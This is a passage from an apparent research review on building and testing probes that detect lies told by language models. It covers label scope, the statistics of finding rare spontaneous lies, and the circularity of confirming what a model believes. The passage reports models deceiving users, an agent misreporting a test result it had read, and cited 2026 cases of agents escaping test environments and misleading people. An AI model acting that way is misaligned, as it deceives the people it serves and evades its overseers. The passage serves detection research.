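Part of the disagreement is about what the label should cover. FIBS excludes evasions and misleading truths, which are among the 16 kinds that Natarajan and colleagues studied. A perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would therefore miss a salesman who misleads customers with carefully chosen facts. Broad data currently looks better for detecting falsehoods, because it has produced probes that work on lies absent from the training set. Nobody has shown that one detector is enough for deception in the wider sense.

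#### The missing evidence from real use

A decisive test would need lies that deployed models told without being asked to, sorted by kind. Researchers could then compare a general probe with a specialist probe for each kind, using the same model and equally careful training. If the general probe matched the specialists on every kind of lie, including kinds absent from its training data, there would be little reason to maintain separate probes.

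Each lie would need to be paired with honest replies from similar conversations to keep the probe from relying on the prompt. It would also need evidence of what the model believed, such as a test result that an agent read and then misreported. Researchers would have to establish the motive by rerunning the conversation without the incentive and checking whether the false claim disappeared.

Such examples are scarce partly because models seldom deceive people spontaneously. If one reply in 10,000 contains a certain kind of lie, finding 30 of them would mean checking about 300,000 replies. Even then, if a detector caught 27 of the 30, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 98 per cent. The lies people notice are also likely to be the clumsy ones.

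A model's written reasoning makes lies easier to label, but only when the reasoning spells them out. Smith and colleagues warn that a detector tested on such lies might merely recognise deception that the model has put into words. Cooney and colleagues point out that the underlying problem is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only confirm lies that they can detect some other way.

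A few examples may come from cases in 2026, cited by Hollinsworth and colleagues, in which AI agents escaped their test environments and tried to mislead people. Researchers could use the logs to see what an agent had read before it made a false claim. The logs would be most useful if the companies also released ordinary sessions from the same agents. Even then, the logs would cover only the kinds of deception that the agents happened to use.
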